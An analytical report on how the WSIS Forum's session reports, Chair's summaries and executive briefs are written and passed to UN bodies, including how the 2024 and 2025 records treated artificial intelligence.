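# The outcome documents, Chair's summaries and executive briefs of the WSIS Forum

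## What the Forum publishes and who writes it

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a United Nations summit on digital technology and development, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The name now also covers its follow-up process. In 2003 governments divided the work into eleven "action lines", numbered C1 to C11, which include infrastructure (C2), skills (C4), security (C5) and ethics (C10). C7, on applications of the technology, is divided into eight more, from e-government to e-science. The UN General Assembly reviewed progress in 2015 and 2025 and will do so again in 2035.

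The WSIS Forum is the yearly Geneva meeting on carrying out the summit's decisions. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, hosts it together with Switzerland. Three other UN bodies help organize it: UNESCO (education, science and culture), UNDP (development) and UNCTAD (trade and development). The timeline in ITU's *Final Briefing of the Open Consultation Process* (2026) traces the Forum to a cluster of WSIS events in 2006. In review years the Forum goes by other names, such as the WSIS+10 High-Level Event in 2014 and the WSIS+20 High-Level Event in 2025.

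Registration is free and open to everyone, and much of the programme consists of sessions that outside organizations request through an open consultation. The 2026 Forum, from 6 to 10 July, had more than 250 sessions and about 1,000 speakers, according to ITU's *Highlights and Outcomes* (2026). Nobody could attend and write up every session, so ITU publishes several kinds of record, whose authors differ a good deal in what they saw and in what they have at stake.

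### The session form

Most of the material starts as a short form that a session's own organizers fill in. Session 126 of 2026, which lasted 45 minutes on the Monday morning, is a fair example. UNDP's Egypt office and Egypt's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology organized it, and their form, UNDP Egypt's *Redefining Digital Citizenship* (2026), is two pages long.

The organizers listed eight points under "Key Issues discussed", including AI literacy for all ages and the need to move AI governance from principles to practice. The next heading, "Key Outcomes", has three prompts, for findings, announcements, and agreements or commitments. Under announcements, they reported that an organization called Co-Develop was about to launch a guide for governments building digital public infrastructure, and that Egypt was setting up an AI Audit Lab as a first step towards a "sandbox"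 for testing AI. They reported no agreements or commitments, writing only that speakers had stressed the importance of collaboration. The four recommendations under "Forward-Looking Actions" are too general to require anyone in particular to act.

UNDP is one of the Audit Lab's supporters. The ministry is part of the government that is building the lab, and the minister, Raafat Hendy, chaired the Forum that year. This is not improper, since the form is openly the hosts' account of their own event, but it means that UNDP Egypt was describing its own panel when it reported that speakers "reached broad consensus".

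ITU posts the forms on its *Sessions Outcomes* web page, where session 126 is the third entry. The page has about a hundred entries, well under half of the 250 sessions ITU counts, but that count includes ceremonies and social events that probably don't need a form. The organizers listed include UN agencies, universities, campaign groups and consultancies. TikTok reported on its own session about AI literacy, and the security company Kaspersky on one about cybersecurity for small firms.

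### The Forum outcome document

The forms then go into a single compilation, the Forum outcome document. In late July 2026 ITU still marked that year's edition "Available Soon", so the last step for session 126 has to be inferred from the previous year's edition. In ITU's *WSIS+20 High-Level Event 2025 Outcome Document* (2025), a comparable session by UNDP Egypt, on partnerships for AI in Arab public services, opens the chapter of "interactive sessions" on page 204. The document is 376 pages long and is marked "Draft" on its cover. Besides session reports, it has chapters on the prizes, the photo contest and the press coverage, including the share of reporters who opened ITU's emails.

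ITU seems to edit the Forum outcome document lightly. The introduction to the 2025 edition gives around 200 sessions and 11,000 participants, including those who joined remotely. Five pages later, the figures are nearly 250 sessions and 11,000 participants in person, with many more online. The document has no drafting committee, which would probably have caught the inconsistency, and no delegation has to approve it.

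In a disclaimer at the front of the 2025 document, ITU describes it as a compilation of outcomes from the organizations responsible for each session and says that ITU "does not hold any responsibility" for them. Nearly the same disclaimer appears in ITU's *Outcome Document* (2015) and *WSIS Forum 2016 Outcome Document* (2016). The main difference is that the earlier versions refer to "session descriptions" instead of "outcomes". That wording fits how those editions came about. Both have "Programme Brochure" printed at the top of their pages. The 2015 edition is version 1.2, dated the last day of the Forum, with a note that ITU would update it throughout the week, so it looks like a conference programme to which results were added as they came in.

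ITU runs many sessions itself, including several on the action lines. It is the responsible organization for those sessions, so the disclaimer does not separate ITU from the text.

### The facilitators' summaries and the executive brief

Ministers, regulators, executives and civil society leaders mostly speak in the Leaders TalkX, which are short moderated panels. The Forum held 13 of these panels in 2025 and 12 in 2026. The moderators, called High-Level Track Facilitators, come from civil society, academia, business and the technical community, and are nominated by those groups. Each writes a summary of their panel under their own name, usually in one to three pages. ITU's *High-Level Track Facilitators Session Summaries* (2026) contains the summaries for 2026.

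Some facilitators follow a template. Valeria Betancourt of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, wrote under these headings:

- Introduction
- Achievements
- Fresh priorities
- Emerging trends
- Opportunities
- Key challenges
- Links to WSIS Action Lines
- Vision for WSIS beyond 2025

The last of these was already out of date in July 2026, so the template probably stayed in use after the review it was meant for. Lucien Castex of AFNIC, which runs France's internet domain, ignored the headings and wrote a page and a half of plain prose. Nandini Chami of the Indian organization IT for Change used two headings from the session form, "Key issues discussed" and "Forward-looking actions". Anyone who compared panels by collecting only the text under "Key challenges" would miss the challenges Castex discusses, because he has no separate section for them.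 ITU compiled the summaries loosely here too, printing Castex's under the title of Betancourt's session although Castex's panel was about partnerships for "intelligent societies".

ITU's *High-Level Outcomes and Executive Brief* (2025) covers the same high-level sessions at much greater length, in more than 200 pages. It opens with summaries of two roundtables, one of ministers and one of regulators, and then gives each Leaders TalkX between 11 and 26 pages. The facilitators' texts for all 13 panels fit into a separate file of under 40 pages or so. The brief came out within a month of the Forum. ITU's Secretary-General was already referring readers to it in *WSIS+20 High-Level Event 2025 Outcomes* (2025), an ITU report dated 8 August.

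Unlike the facilitators' texts, the summary of the ministerial roundtable has no named author. It contains "recommendations" that "emerged from the discussion", one of which is that ITU should keep its leading role in the WSIS process. Several ministers probably did say this, since ITU is a body of their own governments. But ITU both publishes the recommendation and benefits from it, and readers cannot tell from the summary how many of the ministers present supported it.

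### Who drafts the Chair's summary

A minister chairs each Forum: Albert Rösti of Switzerland in 2024, Solly Malatsi of South Africa in 2025 and Hendy of Egypt in 2026. The Chair presents a summary at the closing ceremony. Of the Forum's records, this summary is the one people are most likely to read and the one whose authorship is hardest to establish.

The evidence suggests that the Swiss government wrote the 2024 Chair's summary. Rösti said when he took the chair that he intended to prepare a summary, according to *Handover of Chairship and the Appointment of Chair of WSIS+20 Forum*, a session report from Digital Watch, a digital policy observatory. On the closing day Jorge Cancio circulated the text as "just published" in a mailing list message, *WSIS20ForumHighLevelEvent2024-ChairsSummary.pdf* (2024), and a colleague from another organization congratulated him on it. Two days later Switzerland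 submitted the summary to the ITU Council under its own name, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Forum High-Level Event 2024* (2024). ITU's *Highlights, Announcements, and Key Outcomes* (2024) describes the summary as giving the discussions "from the Chair's perspective", which makes it the view of one prominent participant.

No source identifies who drafted the 2025 and 2026 summaries. Malatsi's *Chair's Summary* (2025) is a report of well over 3,000 words, partly in the first person, while Hendy's *Chair's Summary for the WSIS 2026 Forum* (2026) is a two-page closing speech. Both share wording with ITU's publications. The phrase "the WSIS architecture as the implementation platform for a shared digital future" appears in Malatsi's text, the introduction to ITU's outcome document and the Secretary-General's report. Hendy's line that countries need interoperable systems rather than identical ones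 appears almost word for word on ITU's highlights page. Either the ministries and the secretariat drafted together or one side borrowed from the other. The overlap doesn't show which, but it is a reason not to treat the Chair's summary and ITU's account as independent sources.

The timetable is another reason to suspect that much of the text is written early. Hendy formally took the chair in a ten-minute slot at 9:15 on 8 July, the third day of the Forum (ITU, *Handover of Chair and the Appointment of Chair of WSIS Forum 2026*, 2026). According to the programme in ITU's *High-Level Track Facilitators Summary and Certificates* (2026), he sat with the facilitators from 3 to 4 p.m. on 10 July while they presented their summaries. The closing ceremony, which included his own summary, began at 4 p.m.

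### The other "outcome document"

Readers often confuse the Forum outcome document with General Assembly resolution 80/173 of 17 December 2025, the WSIS+20 resolution, mostly because their names are similar. The resolution's full title begins "Outcome document". ITU uses the term for both on its 2026 highlights page, which mentions work "in line with the WSIS+20 Outcome Document" (the resolution) and later lists a "WSIS Forum 2026: Outcome Document" (the compilation).

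Member states negotiated the resolution and changed its text in response to objections, whereas session forms go through no comparable process. The states worked from drafts by the ambassadors of Kenya and Albania. CADE's *Revision 1 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released* (2025) records that a revised draft came out on 7 November. Another followed on 3 December, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which opens in the states' own voice with "We, the Ministers and heads of delegations". Delegations disputed the wording to the end, including whether the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's open yearly meeting on internet policy, should have a segment for governments. Global Partners Digital (2025), a civil society organization, reports that states settled on a governmental dialogue in which all stakeholders take part.

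The Forum has come closer to an agreed text once in its recent history, in 2014. That year it produced the usual compilation, with the usual disclaimer, and two short texts of a different kind. The WSIS+10 Statement covered how far the summit's decisions had been carried out, and the WSIS+10 Vision covered what should follow after 2015. Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, credited both to a "preparatory process" in a message that opens ITU's *WSIS+10 High-Level Event 2014 Outcome Document* (2014). So they were drafted before the event, unlike the compiled records, which come out of it. Ban doesn't say in the message who had to consent to the wording, or whether a company or a campaign group counted for as much as a state, so the two texts can't safely be called "negotiated" in the General Assembly's sense.

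Eleven years later, ITU still listed the Statement and the Vision among the references for its report on the 2025 event, along with General Assembly resolutions. The list does not include a compiled outcome document from any Forum.

### "Consensus" without a vote

The word "consensus" appears often in the unnegotiated records. Besides the "broad consensus" of session 126, the 2025 executive brief reports a "strong consensus" among regulators and "unanimous support" among ministers for continuing the WSIS process. Tara Harris of the International Trademark Association wrote of her 2026 panel that "consensus emerged". Malatsi reported a strong consensus that the Forum and its sister meetings were "indispensable".

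At the UN, consensus normally means that every state had the chance to object to a text and none did. The General Assembly adopted the WSIS+20 resolution that way. The Forum had no text to object to, and speakers who disagreed with the summary would have found out only when they read it. Malatsi's summary nonetheless records "consensus for closed collaboration with the private sector". "Closed" is presumably a slip for "closer", which delegates would very likely have corrected if they had had to sign the text.

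The defence is that nobody asked the Forum to negotiate. ITU's account of the resolution gives its mandate as being a platform for sharing information and good practice and "for multistakeholder dialogue". Negotiation would mean deciding who takes part and whose objections count, and most of the people who now propose sessions would lose out. A regulator can also admit more easily that a policy failed when no one will turn the remark into agreed language.

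This is a good reason for leaving the records unnegotiated, but it doesn't justify using the word "consensus" in them. ITU also weakens this defence by listing "building consensus" among the Forum's roles. A record of dialogue doesn't need the word, and Castex's summary mostly avoids it by reporting what each participant said. Tanzania described a partnership that put up 2,352 telecommunications towers, Mozambique stressed the resilience of electricity and broadband, and the Internet Society asked for stakeholders to be included before decisions are made, not after. Readers can check each of these statements with the participant who made it.

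## What the records of 2024 and 2025 say about AI

None of the eleven action lines is about artificial intelligence, so participants at the Forum discuss it under ethics, skills, media and most of the other headings. Since 2017, ITU has also held a separate yearly meeting, the AI for Good Global Summit, with more than 40 UN partners. In 2024 and 2025, the summit and the Forum took place in Geneva in the same week.

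In the 2024 Chair's summary, the Swiss government wrote that UN agencies had worked on AI policy for several years and that AI governance was "omnipresent in all WSIS processes", even though people often called it new. The Swiss didn't say when the Forum first took up AI, but by May 2024 the subject was big enough to have its own section in the summary.

### 2024: too many initiatives

The UN held its first AI Governance Day on 29 May 2024, in the middle of the Forum's week, which probably explains why the AI section of the Swiss summary is mostly about who should govern AI. The Swiss saw "no lack of AI governance initiatives" and listed avoiding "too many AI and digital governance processes" among the tasks for WSIS bodies. Small and developing countries can't afford to send people to every process, so each new one makes it harder for them to be heard. The Swiss called this "governance inflation"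 and proposed the WSIS Forum and the Internet Governance Forum as places where the many processes could meet. Switzerland co-hosts the WSIS Forum, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is still good.

The risks of AI get much less space. One sentence describes the debate as ranging from long-term risks to immediate ones, and the Swiss gave examples only of immediate ones: inequality, jobs, teaching and market monopolies. Under other headings they added that peoples whose culture is missing from the training data may be left out of the knowledge that AI systems pass on, and that combining AI with neurotechnology could threaten human autonomy and dignity. They also suggested that the WSIS community use AI to report on its own events.

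Ministers said even less about AI in 2024, judging by the summary of their roundtable in ITU's executive brief. AI ethics and data protection together make up one of ten themes. Otherwise, the summary mainly treats AI as something WSIS must incorporate to stay relevant, which is a concern more about the WSIS process than about the technology.

The panels in the same brief are more useful because officials described what their governments were doing. Niraj Verma of India's telecommunications department presented a national AI programme with a budget of more than 10,000 crore rupees (about $1.2 billion). It would provide over 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that most AI systems run on. One of its seven parts was called "Safe & Trusted AI". Grigoriy Borisenko, a Russian deputy minister, reported that 360 organizations had voluntarily signed up to ethical principles for AI. Russia had also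 approved 13 experimental legal regimes for drones, driverless vehicles and health care.

Kyoung Yul Bae, who heads a South Korean research institute, contrasted Europe's tight regulation of AI with an American approach that favours business and innovation. He said Korea would regulate particular segments, such as self-driving cars and generative AI. He was openly acknowledging that governments disagree about how far to regulate AI. The Swiss summary does not mention this disagreement.

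Sharon Weinblum, who represents French-speaking Belgium in Geneva, gave the most detailed account of a problem with AI. She said that 60% of the ten million most visited websites have content in English and 3% in French. A language model trained on such material, she argued, will favour what is already common, and its users will be less likely to look up the original source. As an example, she described a model that gave a vague answer to a question about the new wave of Belgian comics and named an author from another country. She wanted governments to require platforms to carry and promote a quota of local work, and to require AI developers to disclose their sources. Liberato Bautista, who moderated the panel, included in his summary her point that minority-language content is hard to find online, but left out training data, quotas and the disclosure of sources.

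### 2025: a summary built on the last one

Malatsi's summary has no section on AI, although AI appears under about half of its headings. Four of the passages have some substance.

On access, Malatsi reported that "stakeholders sounded the alarm" about countries, especially developing ones, that are still left out of new technology. He attributed this to gaps in skills, a lack of local data and poor infrastructure. The proposed remedy is more training, dialogue and standards work through WSIS. He named no country and gave no figure for AI.

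On culture, he warned that AI could reinforce exclusion if developers train it on unrepresentative content. On security, he listed AI-powered cyberattacks, deepfakes (fake but realistic images, audio or video) and digital fraud, along with the protection of children online.

The fourth passage is about standards. According to Malatsi, experts at the Forum said that governing digital technology requires "interoperability among standards bodies", which presumably means that their standards should work together. A year earlier the Swiss had reported that all the relevant international standards bodies were already cooperating. It seems more likely that the Swiss were being polite than that cooperation had broken down in the meantime.

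The most concrete AI proposals came from the youth track. Its 280 participants showed AI tools in African languages and asked for a permanent programme to train young people in AI and green technology.

Several of these passages resemble the Swiss text closely enough to suggest that whoever drafted the 2025 summary started from the 2024 one.

| Subject | 2024 summary | 2025 summary |
|---|---|---|
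| Data, information and knowledge | WSIS bodies "should revitalise the relevance of the concepts" | "Participants emphasized the need" to "reinvigorate the conceptual linkages" |
| Governance by function | "A useful approach would be" to relate governance to the functions it should perform | Discussions "converged on the need for functional governance models" |
| Cultural diversity | A call for "digital diversity", with varied data to deal with bias | A call for "digital diversity", with a warning about "non-representative content" |
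| Standards | Attention to their impact on human rights, e-commerce and cybersecurity | Standards work is "linking technology to human rights, e-commerce, and cybersecurity" |

Borrowing is normal in UN drafting, and the last two rows are unobjectionable. The first two are more of a problem because the Swiss Chair's advice from 2024 reappears in them as something participants said in 2025. Some participants may well have said it, but the idea and much of the phrasing had already appeared thirteen months earlier, which matters to anyone citing Malatsi's summary as evidence that the 2025 discussions "converged" on functional governance.

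The 2025 redrafting also removed the mentions of market monopolies, neurotechnology and long-term risks. It reduced the warning about governance inflation to a general wish to avoid duplication.

### What the ministers recommended, and for whom

The ministerial roundtable of 9 July 2025 had emerging technology as one of its three topics. In the summary in ITU's executive brief, the ministers' concerns about AI are fairness, transparency, governance and new security risks. Three recommendations follow:

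- Governments and others should work together more closely on AI, 5G, connected devices, quantum computing and space technology, "leveraging the ITU's coordination role" and its expertise in standards.
- The WSIS framework should become stronger, so that it can support quick policy responses, training and trustworthy use of technology.
- International cooperation through the UN system should continue, particularly on standards, technical and policy assistance, and the exchange of knowledge.

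None of this is specific to AI. The same sentences could be written about 5G alone, and a government could carry them out mainly by continuing to attend meetings. ITU again benefits. Elsewhere in the summary, participants look to it to deal with broken submarine cables and to bring countries together against fraud and deepfakes.

In the body of the roundtable summary, "several ministers" called for ITU to keep coordinating work on emerging technology. Malatsi attributed the call to ministers without the word "several", which makes the support seem wider. He added that they supported "a draft recommendation" on ITU's role, although according to the brief the recommendations came out of the discussion. If the ministers had a draft to support, someone had written it before they finished talking. This is ordinary practice for a two-hour meeting of ministers, but it makes the recommendation weaker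 evidence of what they would have asked for unprompted.

Participants in the roundtable made one stronger demand, noting that AI-powered cyberattacks "necessitate rules-based regulation", but it isn't in any of the recommendations. In Malatsi's summary, the same threats (AI-powered attacks, deepfakes and fraud) lead to a call for "shared standards and protections". That is weaker, because regulation is binding and a technical standard usually isn't until a law or a contract refers to it. The drafter may not have invented the softer wording, since speakers at the roundtable also wanted "shared standards and safeguards" for new technologies in general, but Malatsi's summary uses the milder of the two phrases available.

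### The ethics panel

The Leaders TalkX on ethics, "Moral pixels", shows the same process in more detail, because ITU's brief contains both the speakers' statements and the summary by the moderator, Anriette Esterhuysen of the Association for Progressive Communications.

Vanessa Matz, the Belgian minister for digital affairs, described AI4Belgium, which brings public and private organizations together and advises on the ethics and law of AI, and a national observatory meant to make the algorithms in public services more transparent. She also said that Belgium wants to keep an offline alternative to every online service. Abdulbaset Albaour of Libya promised data protection laws and action against biased AI systems. Ernesto Rodríguez Hernández of Cuba spoke mostly about education, including 642 computer clubs that have trained more than five million people. He mentioned AI only in passing,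 when he said that his government had approved an AI strategy in 2024.

Jacek Oko, Poland's telecommunications regulator, had to explain how AI could teach people about the risks of AI. He began with deepfakes and disinformation, which he called a fundamental challenge to social cohesion, and said the EU's Digital Services Act was useful but not enough. He also said "Let us not be afraid of AI" and proposed using it as a personal tutor for elderly people, autistic people and people with intellectual disabilities, with charities and teachers in charge.

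Salma Abbasi, who runs a consultancy called eWorldwide Group, was much more worried. She set out six risks:

1. false content
2. bias
3. surveillance
4. manipulation of behaviour, especially of children
5. the decline of critical thinking
6. the loss of local and indigenous knowledge that nobody has digitized

She wanted AI systems that outsiders can audit, human oversight of every AI process, and ways for people to get redress. She said regulation must "move beyond voluntary compliance" to enforceable rules with independent audits.

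Kenya was also listed as a speaker, but ITU printed only a placeholder for its statement. Esterhuysen doesn't mention Kenya, so its official may not have spoken.

Esterhuysen's summary is long and mostly fair. She credited nearly every point to a speaker, so readers can check it. Some points she credited to Libya, such as shared regional data centres, aren't in Albaour's printed statement, though he may have added them when he spoke. She reported Belgium's wish for offline alternatives as a mandate. In her introduction, she wrote that the panel encouraged governments not to be "overwhelmed by fear" of AI's risks, but that was Oko's message, and Abbasi had spent most of her time on reasons for concern.

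Abbasi's demand for enforcement is worth tracing up through the records because it is among the few AI proposals on the panel that would place a burden on anyone. In her own text, she asked for enforceable regulation with independent audits and, separately, for standards that the Global South helps to write. Esterhuysen merged the two into a call for "enforceable global standards". This keeps the force of the demand and the part about the Global South, but makes it less clear who would do the enforcing, since a global standard, unlike a national law, has no obvious enforcer. Esterhuysen also kept auditable algorithms and bias testing in her list of priorities, but left out the independent auditors.

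The passage in Malatsi's summary closest to Abbasi's proposal is a sentence on the "continued importance" of ethical and rights-based approaches in designing and using technology. That sentence would not require any AI company to change anything. The summary leaves out enforcement and human oversight, and it mentions audits only as an idea from the youth track. These omissions don't prove that anyone cut the proposal on purpose. Many speakers said that ethics matters, and a summary of more than 200 sessions has room mainly for such widely shared points.

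### AI in the compiled outcome document

The compilation covers the widest range of AI topics. More than 30 sessions in ITU's outcome document for 2025 have AI in their titles, including 12 of the 15 in the track on emerging technologies. Their subjects include monitoring drifting sand in Saudi Arabia, AI in finance, and the "afterlife", which Bangladesh's finance ministry included in a session on ethical AI and tax revenue.

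Three sessions show the range of organizers and topics. UNESCO ran the official meeting on action line C10, under the title "Ethics in AI and converging technologies". The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, joined ITU and the UN human rights office for a session on building human rights into technical standards for AI. The training organization DiploFoundation, Kenya's mission in Geneva, Microsoft and IT for Change held a session on developing "bottom-up AI" in the Global South.

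The framing of these sessions implies different priorities. Writing rights into standards puts the burden on engineers and standards bodies, and assumes that somebody is building the systems. The session on the Global South was about who gets to build them and, according to its title, what the "international community" should contribute. A government with a small budget might have to choose between sending its few experts to standards meetings and training more of them.

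Malatsi's summary has passages on ethics, standards and countries left behind, but it doesn't connect any of them to a session. The passages on ethics and standards follow the Swiss text of 2024, so their wording is older than the sessions they appear to summarize. Anyone who wants to know what UNESCO's session concluded has to read the session report.

The session reports also tend to overstate what was agreed. At the half-hour opening ceremony on 7 July, UNCTAD contrasted regions that AI is transforming with the "nearly half the globe" shut out of access and governance. Under "Agreements / Commitments", the report on the ceremony lists a pledge to strengthen ethical AI, digital access, skills, cybersecurity and human rights, but it doesn't name anyone who made the pledge.

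### Loss of control, safety testing and catastrophic misuse

Much of the debate about advanced AI concerns three other dangers: that people lose control of a system, that developers release one without adequate safety tests, or that someone uses one to cause mass harm. Neither Chair's summary contains the phrases "loss of control" or "safety testing", or the words "catastrophic" or "existential". Malatsi uses the word "alignment" to mean agreement with the UN's development goals, rather than in the AI research sense of getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend.

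The Swiss mentioned long-term risks without explaining them and referred to "reducing the misuse of AI", but came no closer to discussing harm on a catastrophic scale. The deepfakes, fraud and cyberattacks Malatsi mentioned are also misuse, but he presented them as threats to users and systems and didn't discuss harm on that scale.

Testing does come up in the longer records, but in a different sense. Abbasi wanted tests for bias by gender, ethnicity and culture. The 2025 compilation includes a session by the accounting firm EY on assessing AI systems for "reliable service delivery", and another by the International Federation for Information Processing on professional standards for developing and testing AI. All three concern whether a system is fair and does its job, but a model that passes such tests could still help someone build a weapon.

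The omission of these three dangers from the two summaries is poor evidence that governments were unconcerned about them. The Forum's mandate is development, and its high-level speakers come largely from ministries and regulators that deal with telecommunications. Most of their countries have no advanced models to test, and for many the pressing problem is getting access to AI at all. Delegates who wanted to talk about extreme risks also had AI for Good in the same week, and in 2024 the AI Governance Day. Still, a diplomat who relied on the summaries for a picture of AI risk would have missed these dangers.

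Some people at the Forum discussed AI that acts without human control. László Palkovics, a Hungarian government commissioner, spoke about agentic AI, meaning systems that make decisions and act on their own, and predicted that humanoid robots would be the next step. Lori Schulman of the International Trademark Association, who moderated his panel, recorded Hungary as "concerned" about how to manage this, although his statement opens by comparing the robots to the personal computer and the mobile phone. On the ethics panel, Abbasi was asked how to ensure accountability when algorithms "operate beyond human oversight". Albaour was asked whether people are handing ethical decisions over to machines and, if so, who should set the machines' moral framework. He talked about data protection, bias and better infrastructure, but did not say who should set the framework.

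## How the records reach the CSTD and the General Assembly

In June 2013, the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) received the results of that year's Forum as a list of web addresses. The CSTD is a body of member states that reviews progress on WSIS for its parent body, the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC). In a short paper, the CSTD secretariat (2013) passed on a letter in which ITU's Secretary-General named six documents, including the Forum outcome document and a collection of success stories. The secretariat gave only the Forum's general web address for two of the six. The paper came out on the first day of a five-day session, so delegates who wanted to use the documents had to find and read them during the meeting.

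IISD (2013), a research institute that reports on UN meetings, wrote that the documents would also go to the General Assembly and the ITU Council. The Forum's records still go to all three bodies, but by different routes, and some routes carry much less of the material than others.

### The yearly chain of reports

ECOSOC set up the route through the CSTD in resolution 2006/46, ECOSOC's *Follow-up to the World Summit on the Information Society* (2006). It has three steps:

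1. The UN Secretary-General reports to the CSTD on progress in carrying out the summit's decisions.
2. The CSTD, for which UNCTAD acts as secretariat, assesses that progress and makes recommendations to ECOSOC.
3. ECOSOC informs the General Assembly through its own annual report.

The Forum is not part of this chain. It didn't exist under that name in 2006. The organizers first brought the yearly WSIS events together as the "WSIS Forum" in 2009, according to Digital Watch's *WSIS+20 Process*. The Forum's records enter the chain when an agency sends them to UNCTAD, which decides how much to use. ECOSOC also insisted on preserving the CSTD's "intergovernmental nature". Companies and civil society groups can contribute to the CSTD's discussions, but only governments are members.

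### What UNCTAD kept from the 2025 Forum

On 21 July 2025, ten days after the Forum closed, UNCTAD invited ITU to contribute to the UN Secretary-General's next report. ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, replied on 3 November in a letter published as ITU's *Submissions from entities in the United Nations system, international organizations* (2025). She listed 14 items, each with a link, including the Forum outcome document (number 8), the Chair's summary (number 9) and the executive brief (number 10).

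Bogdan-Martin didn't summarize any of the items or point to specific passages. The last seven all have the same web address, so an UNCTAD official looking for the Forum's conclusions on AI would have had to open that page, choose among the files and read them. UNCTAD posted the letter with a notice that the views were the contributors' own, and the outcome document carries an ITU disclaimer, so neither UN body endorsed the session reports.

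UNCTAD then drafted the UN Secretary-General's *Progress made in the implementation of and follow-up to the outcomes* (2026), which has the document number A/81/62 and the date 9 February 2026. It had contributions from 32 organizations to fit into 17 pages. The Forum got most of paragraph 19. UNCTAD gave the attendance, the number of sessions and four priorities that the discussions had "focused on":

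- universal connectivity
- sustainability and green technology
- ethical AI and emerging technologies
- cooperation among different kinds of stakeholder

That is all UNCTAD wrote about the Forum's discussions of AI. The rest of the paragraph covers the WSIS project database, the prizes and a separate commission on broadband. Four other paragraphs mention the Forum briefly, for example as the place where a UN project to connect schools presented its work.

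UNCTAD gave AI itself more attention. In paragraph 8, it described systems that work with "minimal human intervention", the shortage of chips and data centres, and the argument over whether AI investment has become a bubble. Paragraph 9 has the policy ideas, which UNCTAD took from its own *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*. They include a public disclosure mechanism for AI and shared global infrastructure to give poorer countries access. The Forum's executive brief contained ideas in the same area, such as Salma Abbasi's call for AI systems that outsiders can audit, but UNCTAD used none of them.

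This is understandable, because UNCTAD's staff know their own report and it is based on far more analysis than a panel speech. But it also suggests that a speaker with a proposal for the CSTD would do better to persuade one of the 32 contributors to include it in a submission than to get it into the Forum's records.

The findings of the UN Secretary-General repeat wording from the Chair's summary, although UNCTAD didn't credit it. Malatsi wrote in the summary that WSIS "has evolved into a cornerstone of global digital cooperation", grounded in "inclusivity, development, and shared responsibility". The same sentence appears in the findings, with "international" in place of "global". Malatsi also reported that "there was broad agreement" on keeping WSIS as the central platform for digital cooperation. In the findings this became "There is broad agreement".

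The change of tense turns a minister's impression of a week in Geneva into a general statement about world opinion, issued in the UN Secretary-General's name. UNCTAD may not have taken the sentences directly from Malatsi's summary, since ITU had also sent publications that share wording with it. Whichever document it used, UNCTAD kept praise for the WSIS process but none of the summary's warnings about AI.

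### The CSTD session and ECOSOC's resolution

The CSTD met from 20 to 24 April 2026 and recommended a resolution, which ECOSOC adopted on 21 July as resolution 2026/13. In ECOSOC's *Assessment of the progress made in the implementation of and follow-up to* (2026), governments took note "with satisfaction" of the Secretary-General's report but didn't repeat the report's claim of broad agreement on a central platform.

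Three of the 77 paragraphs mention the Forum. In paragraph 53, governments restated its importance for sharing good practice. In paragraph 56 they recognized it as "an important platform", and in paragraph 66 they told it to take account of the results of the Internet Governance Forum. They didn't mention the Chair's summary, the Forum outcome document or the executive brief anywhere.

The passages on AI draw on decisions of the General Assembly in New York. Paragraph 24, on training and access to computing power, repeats the WSIS+20 resolution almost word for word. In paragraph 55, governments welcomed two bodies that the General Assembly had created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to assess the evidence on risks and benefits, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others to discuss cooperation.

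ECOSOC adopted the text eleven days after the 2026 Forum ended, but the CSTD had recommended it in the spring, so it was not a response to that year's discussions.

### A faster route to New York

The yearly chain was also too slow for the 20-year review. The General Assembly adopted the WSIS+20 resolution on 17 December 2025, almost eight weeks before the date on the Secretary-General's report. To affect the review, the 2025 Forum's results had to reach New York some other way.

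ITU had announced that the Chair's summary and the event's outcomes "will feed into" the review. Malatsi (2025) sent the summary to Philemon Yang, then President of the General Assembly, on 26 August in *Submission of the Chair's Summary of the WSIS+20 High-Level Event*. Yang's office appears to have passed it on to member states on 2 September, judging by the title of the UN General Assembly's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025). The web page with that title has downloads of the first draft of the WSIS+20 resolution and its covering letters, but not of the summary.

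That first draft, known as the zero draft, had come out on 29 August, according to the calendar in ITU's *Ambassadors' Briefing* (2025). Three days left very little time for a letter from Pretoria to change it. But the two ambassadors leading the negotiations had other ways to learn about the views expressed at the Forum. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #83 ITU Call for Inputs on the WSIS+20 Review* records that they took part in a session there on ITU's own consultation about the review, and the summary had been public since July. States also had more than three months of negotiation ahead.

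The UN General Assembly named two inputs in the rules for the review: submissions from states and the CSTD's report on the past 20 years. Digital Watch explains that the Forum came under "other relevant inputs". The Forum does appear in the preamble of the resolution itself, where the Assembly said it was "building on" the CSTD's report, the outcomes of the Internet Governance Forum in Norway, and the "WSIS+20 Forum High-level Event" of July 2025, among other things.

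This is the most direct acknowledgement the Forum received, but states acknowledged only the meeting and named none of its records. They also got the name slightly wrong, as ITU had dropped the word "Forum" from the event's title after 2024. The longer name was already in a February 2025 draft of the review's rules, which ITU circulated as *Letter from President of the General Assembly on the co-facilitators letter* (2025). So the drafters may have put the Forum on the list five months before it had produced anything to build on.

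Malatsi also spoke at the Assembly's December meeting as chair of the July event, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Speakers Push to Close Digital Divides*. States had almost certainly settled the text by then.

### What the Chair asked for and what states decided

Four of Malatsi's requests have a counterpart in the WSIS+20 resolution. Two involve the action line facilitators, the UN agencies that lead the work on each action line (not the moderators of the Forum's panels). Another involves the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024. Many people in the WSIS process worried that the Compact would duplicate their work.

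| Subject | Malatsi's summary, July 2025 | WSIS+20 resolution, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The Forum | It "must continue" to provide a platform for consultation and partnerships | It should "continue to be held on an annual basis" (paragraph 110) |
| Road maps | Facilitators should produce them "at the annual WSIS Forum" | Facilitators should produce them and report to the CSTD in 2027 (paragraph 113) |
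| Targets | "clear targets for the Action Lines" and a "robust monitoring system" | "potential targets, indicators and metrics" (paragraph 113) and a review of existing indicators (paragraph 117) |
| Global Digital Compact | It "must align with and reinforce the WSIS process" | WSIS arrangements should support "coherence with the Global Digital Compact" (paragraph 104) |

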